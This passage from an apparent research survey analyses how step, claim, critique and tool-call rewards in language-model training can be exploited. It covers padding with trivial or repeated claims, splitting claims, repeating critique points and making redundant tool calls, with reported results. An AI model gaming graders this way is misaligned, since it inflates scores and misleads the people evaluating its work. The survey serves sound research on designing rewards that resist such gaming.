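In those groups, summing the scores still favours solutions with more steps. Suppose one wrong solution has three steps and another has six, and every step scores 0.9. The first step of each is credited with its solution's total, which is 2.7 for the shorter solution and 5.4 for the longer one. The average credit over all nine steps is 2.7, so after normalisation the first step of the shorter solution has an advantage of 0 and the first step of the longer one has +1.84.

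Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if every summed score in a group rises by the same amount. That doesn't rule out this exploit, because extra steps raise the sums of earlier steps but not later ones. They acknowledge that VeriGate uses the policy's own division into steps, but they don't report how many steps its policies wrote.

Other methods apply the opposite restriction and give step rewards only when the answer is right. *StructReward* (2026) multiplies its process reward by the correctness of the answer. *H²R* (2026) gives wrong solutions no reward, because 34.2% of wrong responses otherwise received high process scores. A model could get such scores by copying the conclusion it had to prove and padding the argument with invalid steps. The restriction removes any gain from making a wrong solution look better, but it also removes partial credit on hard problems.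 A model can still increase its reward by padding a right solution if the process reward favours padding.

### Training without known answers

VPPO and VeriGate both require a way to identify wrong answers, and shaping with a final potential of zero requires a separate outcome reward. Without an answer key, VeriGate could not determine when to use the step scores. Using them in every group lowered the small model's accuracy to 21.7%, below GRPO's 24.8%.

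A strong teacher model can sometimes replace the answer key. Han and colleagues normally use the teacher's feedback only on problems where a program confirms the teacher's solution. Without this check, a Qwen3-4B policy trained with the strongest teacher fell from 65.7% to 64.9% accuracy, still above GRPO's 61.7%. Weaker teachers were less reliable. With Gemma3-27B as teacher, a Phi-4-mini policy fell from 50.9% to 48.3%, below the 49.8% it reached with GRPO and known answers. A teacher that works from its own wrong solution can approve the same mistake in the policy's work. In a test with 100 solutions, giving Gemma3-27B an incorrect reference solution lowered its accuracy at judging answers from 93% to 51%.

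### Splitting, merging and padding under each reward

| Reward | Splitting | Merging | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPPO | Can pay in wrong solutions | Usually loses credit, because sound text joins the faulty step | Can pay before the error |
| Shaping, final potential of zero | No gain | No gain | No gain, but no penalty |
| Shaping, grader's final score kept | No gain if the final score is unchanged | Can pay with a discount per step | Pays if it raises the final score |
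| VeriGate | Can pay when all answers are wrong | Usually loses credit when all answers are wrong | Can pay when all answers are wrong |

The entries for shaping apply to algorithms that don't subtract an average once per step. For these algorithms, shaping is the only one of the three remedies that removes the gain from moving boundaries, and it doesn't need a per-step penalty like the one in Rahman and colleagues' runs.

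The methods could also be combined. When all answers are wrong, VeriGate could reward changes in a value grader's score instead of sums, which would remove the advantage of having more steps. A run by Zhou and colleagues suggests that such rewards can help on these problems. They trained on PUM's rewards alone, using 5,700 problems that their model had failed in all 16 attempts. After 20 training steps, the policy was about 21 percentage points more accurate than one trained with GRPO. The GRPO policy needed about five times as many training steps to approach the same accuracy. In such a combination, the grader would still set the final score, so the policy could gain by writing endings that the grader overrates.

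## Answers graded as lists of claims, critiques or tool calls

Developers also reward models based on grades for the factual claims in a biography, the criticisms in a review or an agent's calls to outside tools. Each of these rewards can favour a model that produces more of the graded items. They are useful to compare with rewards for reasoning steps because the model often doesn't decide where one item ends and the next begins. For example, a separate program usually divides an answer into factual claims after the model has written it.

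### The share of supported claims

*FActScore* (2023) set the pattern for grading long factual answers. A language model breaks the answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a checker compares each one with a knowledge source:

score = supported facts / all facts in the answer

*OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that the method gives every fact the same weight. The score is therefore a mean of ones and zeros, and padding raises it under the same condition that it raises a mean of step scores. If a biography makes 20 claims and 10 are supported, adding 10 safe claims such as "She was a person" raises its score from 50% to 67%.

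The policy can also gain by writing less. If it keeps only its three highest-confidence claims and all three are right, it scores 100%. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model may score higher by stating fewer facts. The formula can reward both longer and shorter answers, so we can't predict from the formula alone which a policy will learn to write.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much trivial and repeated claims can raise the score. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of such claims.

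| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Repetition helped GPT-2 less, probably because a model must produce a true claim about a person before it can repeat it. In another test, the team replaced about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies with false ones, then added trivial or repeated sentences. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

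Core is a filter that runs between the splitting and the checking. It weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only generic facts, such as that the subject is a person and exists:

weight = −log(probability of the claim, given the generic facts)

It then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, so ten paraphrases of one fact count once. The version used in the experiments also drops claims that follow from the generic facts.

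Core also uses the weights to choose how finely to divide a sentence. "The coin lands heads and tails" could count as one false claim or as two claims, one of them true. If it counts as two, a model that lists every possible answer gets half credit. Core keeps the combined claim whenever its probability is lower than the product of its parts' probabilities, so the sentence scores 0. When a policy splits a faulty step into a correct half and a wrong half, a step grader must likewise either grade the halves together or grade them separately.

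Under a different checker, the filter lowered the score of ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and some of the claims it removed may have deserved credit. Jiang and colleagues did not train a policy to maximise the filtered score, so a policy trained that way might still find claims that are surprising enough to count but of little use to the reader. For answers based on supplied documents, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses a simpler test that checks each sentence against the question alone to find trivially true ones.

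### What policies learned from claim rewards

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a reward with up to three parts. The main part is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. The second grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims, to encourage detail. The third is a bonus when a language model prefers the answer to the original model's. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, and GPT-4o judged the final comparison.

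| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The second and third rows look like padding. Answers became more accurate and contained more true claims, yet GPT-4o preferred them less often. Chen and colleagues found that the policy trained for precision and detail had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, wrote that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The preference bonus largely corrected this, but when the team gave detail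 ten times as much weight, the share of preferred answers fell back to 45.7%.

The paper's introduction warns of the opposite problem, that a policy rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter answers. But in the table, that policy made more supported claims than the original model. The "plus one" in the reward may be part of the reason, because it lowers the reward for very short answers even when they contain no errors. An answer with one claim, which is correct, scores only 0.5, while an answer with nine claims, all correct, scores 0.9.

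Answers did lose detail in some runs reported in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team rewarded Qwen2.5-14B for the average truthfulness of its claims, as judged by a learned grader. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall, which measures the number of supported claims in an answer relative to a target of 32, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On two other benchmarks recall rose slightly, but a judge preferred the new answers in only 36.8% and 15.3% of comparisons. This reward had no "plus one", and it came with a penalty for long answers, which may have encouraged brevity.

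Li and colleagues restored the missing detail with a checklist. They sampled eight answers per question from the original model, kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, and rewarded the policy for covering them. An irrelevant fact matches nothing on the list and so earns nothing from this part of the reward. With the checklist, recall on LongWiki was 68.1% and precision was 55.2%. In a separate run that began from a fine-tuned model, they paired FActScore with a plain reward for the number of claims. Compared with FActScore alone, this raised recall from 47.2% to 61.6% but lowered precision from 64.7% to 56.8%.

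A reproduction from October 2026 gives reason for caution about the evidence for padding. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained five factuality methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They confirmed that this method's reward rises with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but irrelevant. However, the untrained model wrote about as much filler as the trained one. The difference between the team's claim counts before and after removing filler is 1.4 per biography for the untrained model and 1.1 for the trained one. On more general questions, it is 4.0 and 4.4.

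The rerun used only a tenth of the original training, so it doesn't rule out padding in the full run. It shows that the reward favours filler, but not that a policy learned to write it. The counts are also rough. When two people checked the relevance filter, they agreed with only 55% of its removals.

Another of the five methods, FAITH, shortened answers to about one word. Its biographies averaged 0.6 claims and had the highest precision, 37.4%. But FAITH trains on questions with short known answers, so the policy learned to answer briefly from those answers, not from a reward for claim precision.

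An all-or-nothing reward removes the gain from filler. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if the evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise. A true but pointless addition can't raise that reward, and each further claim risks losing it, as it does when a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. To keep answers from becoming empty, the method relies on a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar all-or-nothing reward but replaces the drift penalty with one based on information density.

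### A policy that lists its own claims

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, come closest to the situation with reasoning steps, because their policy divides its own answer. It writes a list of claims with a confidence for each, and a checker grades the list as written. The reward adds up the following amount over all claims:

claim reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.6

Liu and Wang give 1 point for each correct claim and subtract 0.6 for every claim, right or wrong, because the policy could otherwise gain by listing large numbers of claims, many of them wrong. A correct claim therefore earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. When Liu and Wang raised the deduction to 1, a correct claim earned nothing, and the policy became too cautious and its recall fell.

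The policy can still gain by splitting claims, despite the penalty for each claim. If true, "She was born in Paris in 1950" earns 0.4, but splitting it into "She was born in Paris" and "She was born in 1950" earns 0.8. Repeating a correct claim earns another 0.4. The whole list earns −1 if it fails a check for relevance, verifiability or consistency with the policy's reasoning. These checks should discourage irrelevant filler, but none directly limits how finely the policy divides its claims.

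Liu and Wang's main results don't show whether this happened, because they include accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates but not the length of the lists. Accuracy on one benchmark, FactBench, rose from 82.5% to 84.4% in this stage of training. Accuracy here is the share of claims on the policy's own list that are correct, so dividing true statements more finely could also raise it. A separate program split the untrained model's answers into claims.

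### Critiques that match a human's

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the study in which a critic began repeating itself, concerns models that compare two responses, criticise them and pick the better one. Because there are only two choices, a critic can easily pick the right one for bad reasons. The study found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with flawed critiques. The researchers therefore also rewarded critiques for resembling human-written ones.

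They first rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also made. In a test on 49 existing critiques, recall was the most accurate measure they tried. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared all the points, recall correctly identified sound and flawed critiques in 93.9% of cases, against 85.7% for F1, which combines recall with precision. But when they used recall as the training reward, the critic produced too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

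The researchers switched to F1, where precision is the share of the critic's points that match the human's. The critic earned the extra reward if F1 exceeded 0.5 and it had picked the better response. Unmatched points now lower the score, but repeated matches can raise it. Suppose the critic picks the better response and makes three points, one of which matches one of the human's two. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the critic gets no extra reward. If it repeats the matching point twice and the judge counts every copy, precision rises to 3/5 and F1 to 0.55, which earns the reward.

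This may explain the repetition late in training, though the paper gives no count of the repeated critiques. The experiments also used a learned model to predict the reward where no human critique was available, so the repetition may have exploited that model instead.

### Tool calls

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions by calling tools, such as one that looks up a molecular weight. One version of the reward measured recall, the share of the calls in a reference solution that the agent had made with the right arguments. This version did not penalize extra calls.

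| Reward | Calls per question | Calls to a tool already used | Attempts that ended without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of reference calls | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% |
| F1, counting repeated calls | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% |

The reference solutions averaged 3.15 calls. Calling the same tool with different arguments gives the agent another chance to match the reference, though repeating an identical call would not raise recall. The reward also ignored the final answer, so the agent lost nothing by using up its budget before giving one. F1 fixed the problem because a program compared the calls with a known list, so repeated calls counted against the agent. The critics' F1 was easier to exploit because a language model decided what matched.

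Other developers reward tool use directly. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a total of 1, to encourage longer interaction. Success adds 1 and failure subtracts 1. The cap is meant to discourage meaningless repeated calls. It also ensures that a failed attempt, which can total at most 0, scores lower than any success, which totals at least 1. But when every attempt in a group fails, each of the first ten turns with a valid call still raises an attempt's score relative to the others.

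*OpenReward* (2025) avoids that by rewarding tool use only when the final judgment is correct. Without this condition, the model searched too much, and when only the final judgment was rewarded, it searched too little. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a judge that looks for repeated attempts to fix a program, which an agent could satisfy by rerunning the same test command. The paper's remedy gives each tool call either −1 or 0, so no call can earn a positive reward by itself, as with Clip.

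### Who divides the text and who writes it

The policy writes the content in all of these cases, but it controls the units to different degrees.

| Unit | Who or what divides the output | Changes that can raise the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in most factuality rewards | A separate model | Adding safe claims or dropping doubtful ones |
| Claims in Liu and Wang's method | The policy | Splitting or repeating correct claims |
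| Critiques | The judge that compares them | Adding or repeating points |
| Tool calls | The software that runs them | Making extra calls when they are free or earn a reward |

The first and third rows, like the sentence-level padding in FaithRL, show that a reward can favour padding even when the policy doesn't mark the boundaries. Using a separate model to divide the text might still make splitting harder to learn, partly because the model divides text inconsistently. When Amatya and colleagues ran their claim extractor twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists less than half the time.

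Tool calls provide little evidence about splitting, because an agent can't turn one call into two by moving a step boundary. It has to make another call, which uses up part of its budget.

Claims also tend to depend on each other less than reasoning steps do. An irrelevant sentence about immigration law doesn't change whether the rest of a biography is true, and leaving out a doubtful date usually does no harm. But a solution that leaves out a doubtful step may no longer support its conclusion. Rewards for claim precision can therefore encourage brevity in a way that may not carry over to mathematics. None of these studies tests whether a policy would hide a false claim by merging it with true ones.
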